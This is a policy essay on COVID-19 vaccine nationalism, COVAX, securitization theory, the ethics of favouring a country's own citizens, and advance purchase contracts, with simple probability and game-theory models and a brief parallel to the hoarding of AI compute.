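# Vaccine nationalism, the shortfalls of COVAX, and what they suggest about access to AI

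## COVID-19 vaccines, COVAX and the idea of securitization

COVID-19, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread around the world in early 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international health emergency on 30 January and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. Several vaccines were ready before the end of the year, but most of the early doses went to rich countries, whose governments had reserved them by contract. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines among all countries, received its doses late. The rich governments' conduct is usually called "vaccine nationalism". One explanation of it draws on securitization theory, a body of international relations research on what happens when leaders present a problem as a threat to survival.

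A vaccine against a new disease can take more than a decade to develop and license. The record before COVID-19 was four years, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021). Public money did much to shorten the wait. A manufacturer normally wants proof that a vaccine works before it pays for factory capacity, because it loses that money if the vaccine fails. In 2020 governments and donors paid for some of that capacity, or promised to buy doses if the trials succeeded, so production could start while the trials were still running. AstraZeneca began making its vaccine in June 2020, before anyone knew whether a regulator would approve it, helped by about $383 million from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. By the end of the year the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca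 vaccines all had emergency approval in at least one country.

In *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism*, Bollyky and Bown (2020) predicted months before the first approval that vaccines would be scarce despite their rapid development, mostly for industrial reasons. Regulators license each stage of vaccine production and each factory, as well as the finished product. They wrote that a few dozen companies worldwide could fill vials, but far fewer could make the active ingredient to the required quality. Four multinationals in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had long dominated the more sophisticated vaccines, and perhaps a dozen other firms, most of them small, could produce such vaccines at scale. Several leading candidates also relied on technologies that no regulator had ever licensed.

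Copying vaccines could not have quickly solved the shortage either. Generic manufacturers can often reproduce a pill once its patent no longer applies, but Eccleston-Turner and Upton argue that the main barrier for vaccines is unpublished know-how. Others gave patents more weight. India and South Africa proposed a temporary waiver of some international intellectual property rules in October 2020, and Gruszczynski and Wu (2021), in *Between the High Ideals and Reality*, found the rich countries' case against it unpersuasive. But no legal change could have produced billions of doses in the first months, so during that time giving a dose to one person meant delaying someone else's.

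### Vaccine nationalism and the influenza pandemic of 2009

Vaccine nationalism is a government's use of contracts, money or law to get vaccines for its own population ahead of people at higher risk elsewhere. The term was in use by May 2020, when Weintraub, Bitton and Rosenberg (2020) published *The Danger of Vaccine Nationalism* in the *Harvard Business Review*. That autumn, Bollyky and Bown described it in *Foreign Affairs* as a "my country first" approach to allocation. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *The Reemergence of Vaccine Nationalism*, an essay in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ana Santos Rutschman applies it to agreements that reserve most of the new vaccines for a few countries.

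The words "at higher risk elsewhere" matter in the definition because few people object when a government vaccinates its own nurses first. Gruszczynski and Wu cite a United Nations human rights committee that accepted that states give their own citizens some priority. People object when a country vaccinates healthy young adults while health workers and old people in other countries have no vaccines. A government can put its own people first without hoarding, which means reserving more of a scarce good than one needs at the time while others have little or none.

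The practice is older than the term. In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, appeared, and in June the WHO declared the first influenza pandemic in over 40 years. By May, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, rich countries' pre-production contracts had already claimed, in effect, every dose that manufacturers could make. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, says 12 wealthy nations received almost all of the first billion doses.

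Countries with vaccine factories could also restrict exports. Fidler, a legal scholar who published a case study of the episode in 2010, records that the Australian government told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting vaccine to the United States. Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company because it feared that other governments might block exports in a shortage. Canada's choice shows that a country can turn to a domestic supplier purely because it distrusts its allies.

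Donations came late and on the donors' terms. On 17 September 2009 the United States pledged a tenth of its vaccine purchases to the WHO. Six weeks later, with production running behind, the US health secretary said that no vaccine would be donated until all at-risk Americans had access. Fidler points out that rich governments offered to share only after learning that one dose was enough for an adult, which doubled the supply, and that the virus was mild. The WHO also asked each recipient to settle questions of legal liability and write a national deployment plan. Eccleston-Turner and Upton report that in the WHO's African region, the average wait between starting an application and receiving vaccine was 261 days. In many cases the worst of the pandemic had passed by then. Paperwork and weak delivery systems contributed to that delay, along with hoarding by rich countries.

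None of this clearly broke international law. In *International Law and Equitable Access to Vaccines and Antivirals*, Fidler reviewed the WHO's constitution, the human rights treaties and the International Health Regulations and found no specific duty to share vaccines with poorer countries. Those countries had tried to create one. In 2007 Indonesia refused to give the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu, arguing that its own people would probably never get a vaccine developed from them. The refusal forced negotiations in which developing countries asked for binding commitments in exchange for samples. The talks were still deadlocked when H1N1 arrived, and countries with cases shared their samples without asking for anything in return.

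The 2009 swine flu pandemic is a weak test of how much harm unequal access does, because the virus was mild and some health experts doubted that swine flu vaccine was the best use of aid money. It has held up much better as a guide to how governments behave. Fidler predicted that a more severe influenza strain would reinforce the pattern, because rich states would value their freedom of action more in greater danger. COVID-19 came from a different virus, but it was the kind of severe pandemic Fidler had in mind.

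### COVAX

The founders of COVAX knew that in 2009 poorer countries had depended on whatever vaccines richer ones chose to donate. COVAX was meant to order vaccines on behalf of poorer countries, early enough to hold a place in the queue.

COVAX began at the end of April 2020 as the vaccine arm of the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator), a wider programme that also covered tests, treatments and health systems. CEPI managed research and early investment in manufacturing. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, ran purchasing. The WHO advised on policy, regulation and the allocation of doses, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled much of the buying and shipping. Accounts differ on who formally led COVAX. Gruszczynski and Wu name CEPI, Gavi and the WHO, while RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX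 Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the four organisations commissioned, also lists UNICEF as a co-lead.

The name COVAX can refer to several things. The "COVAX pillar" was the whole effort, from developing vaccines to delivering them. It included the COVAX Facility, Gavi's pooled purchasing scheme, which countries at every income level could join. The COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC) was the part of the scheme that used donors' money to buy doses for 92 lower-income economies, known as the AMC92. Richer members paid for their own doses and could also sign separate contracts with manufacturers.

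COVAX's founders set a goal of 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, with about half for developing countries. The first AMC delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, about two months after vaccination began in the richest countries. Supply stayed tight through 2021 and turned to surplus in 2022. In January 2022 the partners launched a delivery programme for 34 countries where coverage was still below 10%, and later that year COVAX switched from distributing whatever doses it had to supplying what countries requested. The WHO ended the international emergency in May 2023, and COVAX closed on 31 December 2023. By RTI International's count, it had distributed nearly 2 billion doses, roughly the number it had aimed to reach by the end of 2021.

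### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Researchers call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it was developed. Buzan and colleagues asked how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which dangers to a state were real and how the state could meet them.

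Their answer starts from the "speech act", the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances do something as well as describe something, as when a person says "I do" at a wedding. On this view, calling something a threat to survival is also an act. If it succeeds, it takes the issue out of ordinary politics, where people argue under established rules, and makes measures acceptable that people would otherwise resist. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, but governments have invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

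A securitization has five parts: a speaker, a threat to survival, a "referent object" (the thing under threat), an audience and exceptional measures. In the American response to COVID-19, the speaker was President Donald Trump and the threat was the virus. PBS NewsHour's *Trump, coronavirus task force speak from the White House* (2020) recorded him on 18 March 2020 claiming the role of a "wartime president" against an invisible enemy. He promised "a total victory" at that day's briefing, according to the White House transcript. The referent object was the American nation. The link to vaccines became explicit in December, when the White House's *Executive Order 13962* (2020) gave "the security of our Nation" as one of its grounds for putting Americans first.

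The exceptional measures came in two steps. In March Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a seventy-year-old law that lets the government steer production by private companies. The December order then instructed the health secretary, in consultation with the defense secretary, to ensure "priority access" for Americans. Other countries would get access once supply was sufficient. The national security adviser, O'Brien (2020), announced that National Security Council staff would finish the strategy for sharing vaccine abroad, which gave security officials a question that health and aid officials might have settled.

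It is harder to say who the audience was and whether it agreed. Buzan and colleagues call an attempt a "securitizing move" and speak of securitization only once the relevant audience has accepted it. On the day of the "wartime" remarks, the Senate approved an aid package that guaranteed sick leave to workers who fell ill, which suggests that legislators accepted that there was an emergency. The vote does little to show that they, or the public, had agreed to put Americans first for a vaccine that did not yet exist, and the December order needed no vote. Stritzel (2007) criticised the theory for internal tensions and for vagueness in its account of speech, speaker and audience, and the American case supports some of that criticism. It is also unclear what counts as "exceptional", since the power in question comes from an old statute and governments buy vaccines for their own citizens every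 winter. The theory seems more useful as a set of questions to ask about a case than as a law of cause and effect.

The idea of securitization does not settle whether the danger is real or what needs protecting. COVID-19 plainly was dangerous, and saying that a government securitized it does not mean that the government exaggerated. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, is often the state, but Buzan and colleagues allow for others, including the planet's climate. Emmanuel Macron, Xi Jinping and the UN secretary-general António Guterres all spoke of COVID-19 vaccines as global public goods, and a leader who saw the threat as one to humanity could have used the same alarm to argue for pooled supply.

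Members of the Copenhagen School generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency powers escape control and one state's precautions can frighten others into taking their own. Critics reply that some dangers, including climate change, must be treated as emergencies if governments are to find the money to address them. The history of COVID-19 vaccines supports both views, since the sense of emergency helped pay for a vaccine within a year but also helped keep the early doses at home. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme, had nearly $10 billion by the summer of 2020, and Bollyky and Bown noted that it planned to supply only Americans.

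Artificial intelligence raises a similar fear. Training and running AI takes computing power ("compute"), which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. If governments come to see advanced AI as a matter of national survival, they may reserve compute for themselves, restrict exports, and leave other countries waiting for both AI's benefits and the tools that make it safer. How far the vaccine record supports this fear depends on how similar AI is to vaccines. Advanced chips, like vaccines, come from a handful of makers who cannot expand production quickly. But trained models differ from vaccines because anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them once their developers release them for download.

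## Why governments put their own populations first

Several writers on global health blame vaccine nationalism on the way governments described the pandemic. The Hastings Center's *Capitalist Philanthropy and Vaccine Imperialism*, for example, links the "securitization of health" to rich countries' inadequate promises to share vaccines. If that is right, calmer language might have left more doses for other countries, but changing how leaders talk in the next emergency will achieve little if governments would have kept the doses anyway.

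### From war talk to vaccine policy

*The threat of thinking in threats* (Sondermann and Ulbert, 2020) explains how talk of war could shape health policy. Such talk presents a disease as an outside enemy and the nation as a single "we". It favours fast defensive measures over slow work on health systems, and it shifts power to the executive, which then looks for national answers. The essay appeared in November 2020, before mass vaccination began, so it could not test this argument against what governments did with their doses.

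The American response fits the early steps of this account. At the 18 March 2020 briefing where he promised victory, Trump compared the sacrifices ahead with those of the Second World War. The defense secretary, Mark Esper, offered up to 5 million respirator masks and 2,000 ventilators from military stocks, according to the White House transcript. At a later briefing, Peter Navarro, a presidential adviser, spoke of the most significant industrial mobilisation since that war, according to that briefing's transcript. Trump also called the disease "the Chinese virus". Sondermann and Ulbert argue that the name made the pandemic look like a traditional security problem, with another country as the source of the threat.

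Holst and van de Pas (2023) write in *The biomedical securitization of global health* that soldiers also gave visible logistical help to vaccination campaigns in many other countries, and that this stirred patriotic feelings at odds with shared responsibility. But they warn against equating the use of soldiers with securitization. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that normally keeps its distance from armies, asked for military help during the West African Ebola epidemic. A government can want an army's aircraft, trucks and logistics staff without meaning to keep vaccines from foreigners.

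The account is weakest at the step from emergency powers to the decision about who gets vaccinated first, because it implies that security officials took that decision away from health officials. But the White House order of December 2020 left the health secretary in charge, and it cited health and the economy as well as national security. The accompanying White House fact sheet gave a simpler reason: taxpayers' money had developed or bought the vaccines. A government could give the same reason even for a vaccine against a minor illness. In 2009, too, it was the US health secretary who held back donations. Health ministries answer to the same governments as defence ministries, and they can put their own populations first without pressure from security officials.

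### The virus as humanity's enemy

On 23 March 2020, five days after Trump's briefing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used very similar language for a different purpose. "Our world faces a common enemy: COVID-19," he said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls for Global Ceasefire*. UN News' *COVID-19* (2020) reported that he called on warring parties to stop fighting each other and face a threat to all humankind. In the terms of securitization theory, humanity had replaced the nation as the referent object.

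The UN Security Council took more than three months to support the ceasefire appeal. Security Council Report's *December 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) attributes the delay to tensions between China and the United States over the pandemic. By the time the Council agreed on a text on 1 July, the appeal was "a dead letter" (Crisis Group, 2021) because the governments and armed groups that had first welcomed it had lost interest.

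The UN Security Council moved faster on vaccines, passing a resolution in February 2021 after two weeks of talks. Its *Resolution 2565 (2021)* (2021) stated that fighting the pandemic required greater international cooperation and solidarity. But it only "invites donation" of doses from developed economies and others able to give, as Philstar's *UN adopts resolution urging equitable access to vaccines* (2021) reported. Such an invitation sets no quantity or deadline, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

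Guterres's appeal to humanity bound nobody, partly because he controlled no vaccines. Trump could follow a speech with an order to federal agencies, but the secretary-general depended on the governments whose priorities he wanted to change. He could not invoke any duty under international law to share vaccines. The emergency measure he first asked for was also a ceasefire, which would not have moved vaccines from rich countries to poor ones.

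Sondermann and Ulbert point out that the WHO had promoted the idea of global health security since the early 2000s. Governments had become more aware of shared risks, but they still aimed to protect national health. The idea also leaves out relations between countries, even though some countries are far more exposed than others. Saying that a virus threatens everyone does not settle who should be vaccinated first. A health minister in Berlin or Ottawa could agree with Guterres and still vaccinate people at home first, since they are also part of humanity.

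### Shao's three conditions

Shao (2025), in *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?*, makes security one of three conditions that must all hold before vaccine nationalism appears:

- Vaccines are scarce. When there are enough, they become ordinary commodities and countries stop competing for them.
- The disease has escalated from a health issue into a national security issue. Otherwise, Shao argues, medical professionals would decide who goes first, using medical ethics.
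- The disease has spread worldwide. Countries outside the affected area have little use for a vaccine against a regional disease such as yellow fever.

If all three are necessary, removing any one should prevent vaccine nationalism, and Shao proposes ways to address each. Better mRNA technology and more factories in poorer countries would reduce scarcity. Drugs that lower the death rate, as dexamethasone did for COVID-19, would reduce the panic that turns a disease into a security issue. Better surveillance and quarantine would slow the spread of the disease.

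Shao admits that faster production can shorten a shortage but not prevent it, because no country can afford to keep factories running at crisis levels in normal times. Drugs have a similar drawback because governments can hoard them too, as some did during COVID-19.

To address the second condition, Shao proposes making the disease less deadly and does not mention changing what leaders say. On this account, a pandemic becomes a security issue because it kills many people, closes factories and frightens the public. That may well be true, but it gives little support to the idea that the language of war caused the harm.

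The 2009 H1N1 pandemic is a possible counterexample to Shao's claim that all three conditions are necessary. He writes that only a highly infectious disease with high mortality can set off vaccine nationalism, but H1N1 was mild and rich countries still claimed the early supply. Shao could reply that they signed their contracts because they feared the pandemic would be worse. If so, expecting a dangerous pandemic is enough to set off vaccine nationalism, and a treatment that arrives after the contracts are signed is too late to prevent it.

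Ebola fits the theory better. Sondermann and Ulbert note that Security Council resolutions treated it as a threat to international security, and Holst and van de Pas add that it led to the first UN mission set up to control a disease. Yet no worldwide competition for vaccines followed. No licensed Ebola vaccine existed during the West African epidemic, and few people outside the region would have needed one. Treating a disease as a security threat is therefore not enough to cause vaccine nationalism, though it may contribute when a vaccine is both scarce and wanted everywhere.

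### Domestic politics and self-interest

A rival explanation is that leaders answer to voters at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and also with legislators, parties and voters at home. An agreement that suits the foreign governments will fail if it has too little domestic support. Sharing the first vaccines would have lost leaders a great deal of support, because voters would have noticed every week of extra waiting, while most of the people who benefited lived abroad and could not vote for them.

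Trump faced an election in November 2020, and Benjamin Netanyahu faced one in Israel the following March. Netanyahu put the vaccination drive at the centre of his campaign and personally negotiated with Pfizer's chief executive. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in the spring of 2020 to help get a vaccine to every corner of the world. A year later, with member states angry about slow deliveries, she was exchanging texts with the same Pfizer executive about doses for the EU. Public opinion gave leaders little reason to behave differently. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) cites an April 2021 news report that most Americans thought they should be vaccinated before their country donated doses abroad.

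The same conduct can also be explained without elections. Every government had lives to save and an economy to reopen, and there were not enough doses for all of them to do it at once. Shao takes this view, quoting Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, who called world politics a "self-help system". Shao also applies it to critics of vaccine nationalism. In May 2020 leaders of some poorer countries joined former heads of government and others in calling for free vaccines for everyone, with priority for health workers, vulnerable people and poor countries. Shao suspects that the leaders of the poorer countries joined the call so that their own countries would get doses sooner. Perhaps they did, but if keeping vaccines and asking others to share them both count as self-interest, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

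The two explanations differ over whether governments act to keep their leaders in office or to help their countries recover. Governments that don't face competitive elections should help distinguish between them. China exported large numbers of doses in early 2021 while most of its own people were still unvaccinated, which fits the electoral explanation. But China also had very few infections at the time, so waiting was less harmful to its population than it would have been to Americans or Italians.

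### Testing the explanations against each other

The language of war had no visible effect on how France and Germany bought vaccines. The two countries offer a rough test of whether such language caused vaccine nationalism. If it did, governments that used it should have held on to more vaccine than equally rich governments that avoided it. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war. A few weeks later Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, told Germans that the pandemic was not a war and called it a test of humanity. In June the two countries joined Italy and the Netherlands in an alliance to buy vaccines, and the EU then took over the buying for all its members.

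Germans did hear other emergency language, however. Chancellor Angela Merkel called the pandemic the greatest challenge since the Second World War. Because securitization does not depend on the word "war", the European comparison is better evidence against the war metaphor than against emergency framing in general.

Canada had bought enough vaccine to cover each citizen five times, according to *Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021). When the procurement minister, Anita Anand, announced a contract in August 2020, she said that "intense global competition" called for an aggressive approach. Her argument was based on scarcity, and it also suggests that hoarding spreads between governments, since each has more reason to order early once it sees others doing so.

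The timing of the change in American policy also suggests that governments kept vaccines for their own populations because supply was short. In May 2021, when the United States had plenty of vaccine for the adults who wanted it, President Joe Biden promised that the country would become an "arsenal of vaccines" for the rest of the world, borrowing a phrase from the Second World War. War imagery had been common under Trump too, but Biden used it to justify exports. Biden was also friendlier to international organisations than Trump had been, so supply cannot explain all of the change. Shao's observation that vaccine nationalism peaked in 2021 and faded as production soared supports the same explanation, although people's fear of the virus was fading over the same period.

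In the 2009 pandemic, rich governments claimed the early supply without casting themselves as wartime leaders, but security thinking may still have influenced their contracts. Sondermann and Ulbert describe three decades in which governments increasingly treated infectious diseases as security concerns, and officials who signed influenza contracts before 2009 worked in that climate. *The role of health systems for health security* (Brown, Bridge and colleagues, 2022) reviewed two decades of research and found a similar tendency to treat health security as a matter of exceptional emergencies and of protecting states. Academic research is still poor evidence of why a cabinet ordered a particular number of doses. Minutes and internal advice from 2020 would be much better, especially if they recorded how officials chose the quantities.

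On present evidence, scarcity and governments' dependence on their own populations seem enough to explain why rich countries vaccinated their own people first. Treating vaccines as a security issue probably mattered more for the methods they used, such as emergency industrial powers, and for how they later decided which foreigners should get doses.

### Vaccine diplomacy

Several governments sent vaccines to countries they wanted to influence, in some cases while many of their own people were still waiting for doses. This use of vaccines to advance foreign policy is called vaccine diplomacy. Concern for citizens' health alone does not explain it, because a government with only that aim would keep vaccines until it had enough and would not care who got the rest.

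China gave vaccines first to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Holzer, Manríquez Roa and colleagues (2022) in *Charity or empowerment?*. India used vaccines to gain influence in the Asia-Pacific region, and Russia gave them to countries willing to buy its Sputnik V vaccine. Russia also licensed Sputnik V to 34 foreign drug companies and sent scientists to train their staff, sharing its technology more generously than most Western manufacturers did. Holzer and colleagues take this as proof that such transfers are feasible, but warn that a country may come to depend on a government that is its only source of technology.

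The American plan had a similar slant. O'Brien, the national security adviser, said that surplus doses would go to "our allies, partners, and others", in that order. The December order assigned the work to agencies including the Export-Import Bank and a development finance corporation, as well as the aid agency. Other countries attached plainer conditions to some offers. Danish journalists reported that Rwanda turned down 250,000 doses after learning that Denmark hoped for help with hosting deported asylum seekers.

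Gifts like these may have gained the donors less than they hoped. *Mapping Covid-19 Vaccine Diplomacy* (De la Torre Velasco, Katz and colleagues, 2022), a student project at Columbia University, found that purchases from manufacturers far exceeded donations. Most wealthy governments had decided that early contracts for their own populations best served their interests. China's exports had almost disappeared by 2022, as it turned back to vaccinating people at home and its customers switched to more effective vaccines. Russia failed to fulfil some contracts, then lost any goodwill it had left by invading Ukraine. Shipments brought the most influence while vaccines were scarce, but that was also when governments found it hardest to spare them.

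A dose from a self-interested donor worked as well as any other. The harm came from the order in which countries received doses, because a country's strategic value to a donor has little to do with how many unvaccinated nurses it has.

### How far a government may favour its own people

Shao argues that vaccine nationalism is immoral by the standards of medical ethics, which puts the people at highest risk first wherever they live. But Shao finds it acceptable by the standards of political ethics, because states must look after themselves and governments owe their legitimacy partly to protecting their citizens. Here Shao moves too quickly from how states behave to what they are morally allowed to do, since a government can have a duty to its citizens without that duty being unlimited.

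The philosopher Cécile Fabre says in a Carnegie Council interview, *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), that the more plausible form of the nationalist argument rests on residence, not ethnicity. On this view, people who live under the authority of the same state owe one another a priority that they do not owe to people who live elsewhere. *What in the world is global health?* adds that people who lean towards vaccine nationalism may still care about fairness. They may believe that a fair government gives its own citizens some priority, in which case defining fairness as "distribution by need" simply assumes that they are wrong.

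Beaton and colleagues examine the main arguments for favouring compatriots and find that none supports hoarding. One is that states are a convenient division of labour. People may do better when each has an assigned government, just as patients do better when each has an assigned doctor. But that holds only if every government can do its job, and in 2021 many could not get vaccines at a price they could afford.

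Another argument is that citizens owe each other more than they owe strangers because they obey the same laws, pay the same taxes and keep the same economy going. Beaton and colleagues reply that two people cannot cancel their debts to everyone else by making a pact with each other. They add that the philosophers who defend this view mostly use it to argue for greater equality at home, and accept that basic duties to foreigners remain.

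The hardest case for critics of national priority comes from David Miller, a political philosopher who holds that belonging to a nation creates duties of its own. In 2007 Miller imagined a flu pandemic in which a government has only enough vaccine for a limited number of vulnerable people. He thought it could vaccinate all its own vulnerable citizens before sending any doses abroad, even if some foreigners were at greater risk and would get nothing from their own health services. The case is hard because the needs on both sides are urgent, so critics cannot accuse the government of putting its citizens' comfort before foreigners' lives.

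Even so, in Miller's example only vulnerable citizens get priority, and the surplus goes abroad. The example does not justify vaccinating healthy 25-year-olds while health workers elsewhere go without. Miller also accepts that a government forced into such a choice must work to end the conditions behind it. Beaton and colleagues take that work to include aid or the suspension of patents.

Beaton and colleagues set two further limits. The first rests on the difference between failing to help people and depriving them. A government that buys more scarce vaccine than it needs deprives others of doses they could have bought, and Beaton and colleagues put the American purchase of the antiviral drug remdesivir in the same category. The second limit concerns the source of a country's wealth. They see no particular problem if Canada outbids Britain, but they question its right to outbid Zimbabwe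 if its wealth reflects unfair advantages. This limit is much harder to apply, because nobody can say how much of Canada's purchasing power it would rule out, but the objection to buying more than a country needs doesn't depend on it.

Many writers take a middle position. Lie and Miller (2021), in *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine*, argue that governments have a right and a duty to secure vaccines for their citizens first, but that doing so is unethical without a properly funded effort to supply everyone else over time. Holzer and colleagues also accept moderate national priority and reject hoarding. Neither position specifies when a government should start sending doses abroad.

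*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* proposes the fair priority for residents framework, under which a government may keep the doses it needs to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, provided it also takes reasonable public health measures. After that, it must do its part to protect people elsewhere. Influenza is the benchmark because societies already live with its death toll without declaring an emergency or imposing severe lockdowns. The framework does not let a government keep extra doses just because its country developed the vaccine or its taxpayers funded it. Nor may a government keep more to make up for its own poor handling of the pandemic, or to relieve remaining economic and social burdens.

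The exclusion of economic burdens is the most debatable of these, since closed schools and lost jobs also do serious harm. The standard is hard to apply in advance, too. A minister who expects a new variant in the autumn can always find a reason to hold a reserve. In the summer of 2020, governments ordered unproven vaccines from several companies at once in case some failed. An order for enough doses to cover the population several times over could be sensible insurance when signed and become hoarding a year later, if the vaccines worked and the government still refused to give up its place in the queue.

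## How advance purchase agreements took the early supply

When regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, rich governments already held contracts for most of the doses factories would make over the next few months. These contracts were advance purchase agreements (APAs), in which a buyer commits to doses of a vaccine before a regulator has approved it, and often before anyone knows whether it works. Rich countries had bought influenza vaccine in much the same way in 2009.

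### What the contracts contained

The European Commission negotiated for all 27 EU member states and signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers between August 2020 and November 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Eight of the contracts were advance purchase agreements, and the other three were purchases of vaccines that already had EU approval.

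Under its APAs, the Commission had given manufacturers more than €2.55 billion in down payments by the end of 2021. The money helped them develop their vaccines and prepare factories while trials were still running. A down payment counted towards the price of the doses if the vaccine won approval, but the EU might not recover all of it if the vaccine failed.

Under the EU's advance purchase agreements, manufacturers received a down payment and reserved a set number of doses at an agreed price. Most contracts also gave the EU an option to buy more doses later. The first contract, with AstraZeneca, covered 300 million doses and an option on another 100 million. The contract with Sanofi and GSK was only for an option on 300 million doses, but the companies still received a down payment. Options suit a buyer that can't predict how many doses it will need, but a manufacturer that may have to honour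 one can't safely promise the same factory time to another customer.

The delivery dates were less firm than the quantities. Most of the EU's contracts treated the schedule as provisional, and four freed the company from liability for late deliveries. The Commission later got better terms, and four of the more recent contracts cut the price of doses that arrived late.

Governments also took over much of the legal risk. In the EU, a person harmed by a vaccine could still sue the manufacturer, but the member state that had administered it would normally pay the compensation and the company's legal costs. The United States gave manufacturers immunity from such lawsuits. Governments paid nothing for these promises at signing but could owe large sums later, a risk that large economies can bear more easily than small ones. In talks with some poorer countries, companies also asked for state assets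 as collateral.

An early contract usually brought an early place in the queue, but even a very rich buyer could lose its place to one with a better contract. The UK negotiated priority clauses in four of its first five APAs. None of the EU's eight APAs explicitly gave it priority if world demand exceeded supply. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses it had agreed to send the EU. A Brussels court ruled that June that the company had intentionally breached its contract. AstraZeneca had chosen not to supply the EU from factories in the Netherlands and Oxford, which gave the UK priority.

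*Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes similar American contracts. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received public money in stages, and officials could decide at each stage whether to continue. In August 2020 it agreed to supply 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the vaccine won emergency authorisation by the end of January. Pfizer took no money in advance and agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only after authorisation and as the doses arrived. Pfizer therefore carried much more of the risk of failure, but it knew it had a large customer if the vaccine worked.

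### Why governments ordered from several makers

In mid-2020, a government that ordered from only one company could easily have ended up with no vaccine. Ordering from several reduced that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that six companies are each developing a vaccine, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of success. Each person needs two doses, and the government orders two doses per person from every company it signs with.

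| Companies under contract | Chance that at least one vaccine works | Average doses delivered per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 5 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 6 |

The chance that all six fail is one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64, so the chance that at least one works is 98.4%. On average, three of the six succeed and deliver six doses per person, three times what the population needs. Each extra contract raises the chance of having a vaccine by less than the one before. The sixth adds only 1.6 percentage points, along with an average of one more dose per person. A finance minister might still think it worth paying for, since a few more weeks of lockdown could cost far more than a stock of unused vaccine.

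The American record was close to the example. By the autumn of 2020 the government had contracts for at least 100 million doses each with the companies behind six candidates. Three of these, from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had emergency authorisation by the end of February 2021. The other three, from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi-GSK, had none by the end of that year. Bown also cites a model by Ahuja and colleagues which suggests that the United States should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 candidates.

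Real vaccine candidates are less independent than those in the example, because two that are based on the same technology may fail for the same reason. Six contracts therefore give less protection than the table shows. This was a good reason to spread orders across technologies, and the EU's eight candidates used four different ones.

The harm to other countries depends on how much the factories can make. Suppose a rich country and a poor country each have 100 million people. Each of the six companies can make 200 million doses in the first year, nobody can add capacity in that time, and the rich country has ordered every dose. If three vaccines work, the factories produce 600 million doses. The rich country needs 200 million and has rights to the other 400 million, twice what the poor country needs. The poor country gets nothing until the rich one has received its full order or given up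 part of its claim.

Suppose instead that the two countries split the factories' output equally. There is an 89.1% chance that two or more vaccines work, which would provide two doses for everyone in both countries. If exactly one works, each country can vaccinate half its people. The poor country's chance of vaccinating everyone in the first year rises from zero to 89.1%, while the rich country's falls from 98.4% to 89.1%. Sharing does far more good than harm, but the rich country's government has to explain the extra risk to its voters.

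### Buying alone or pooling

Rich governments were also competing with one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple model of their position. Suppose two equally rich governments, A and B, can each put their money into a shared pool or buy alone. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for each government from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

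| | B pools | B buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A pools** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A buys alone** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If countries A and B pool their vaccine purchases, they stop bidding against each other and the people at highest risk in both countries go first, which should end the pandemic sooner. If only A buys alone, A moves to the front of the queue and B waits. If both buy alone, both pay more and neither gets ahead of the other in the queue. A does better by buying alone whatever B does, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B pools and 2 instead of 1 if B buys alone. The same is true for B, so both buy alone and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pooling. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

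Some of the evidence fits. Taylor (2021) wrote in *What have we learned in one year of COVAX?* that economic and epidemiological modelling had suggested sharing would be best for everyone, but that national leaders would put their own people first whenever they could. Canada's procurement minister reasoned much as government A does when she cited competition from other buyers as her reason for buying aggressively.

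The table fits the most powerful buyers less well. The UK already had contracts for all the leading candidates, and Eccleston-Turner and Upton struggled to see what more COVAX could offer it. A government that expects to be near the front of the queue when everyone buys alone may prefer that outcome to pooling. It then faces no dilemma, even though its choice leaves other countries worse off. EU officials at first advised member states against joining COVAX because they expected "higher prices and later supplies". They seem to have thought the pool was a worse deal for Europe, whatever other governments did. The EU joined in September 2020 but kept buying for itself.

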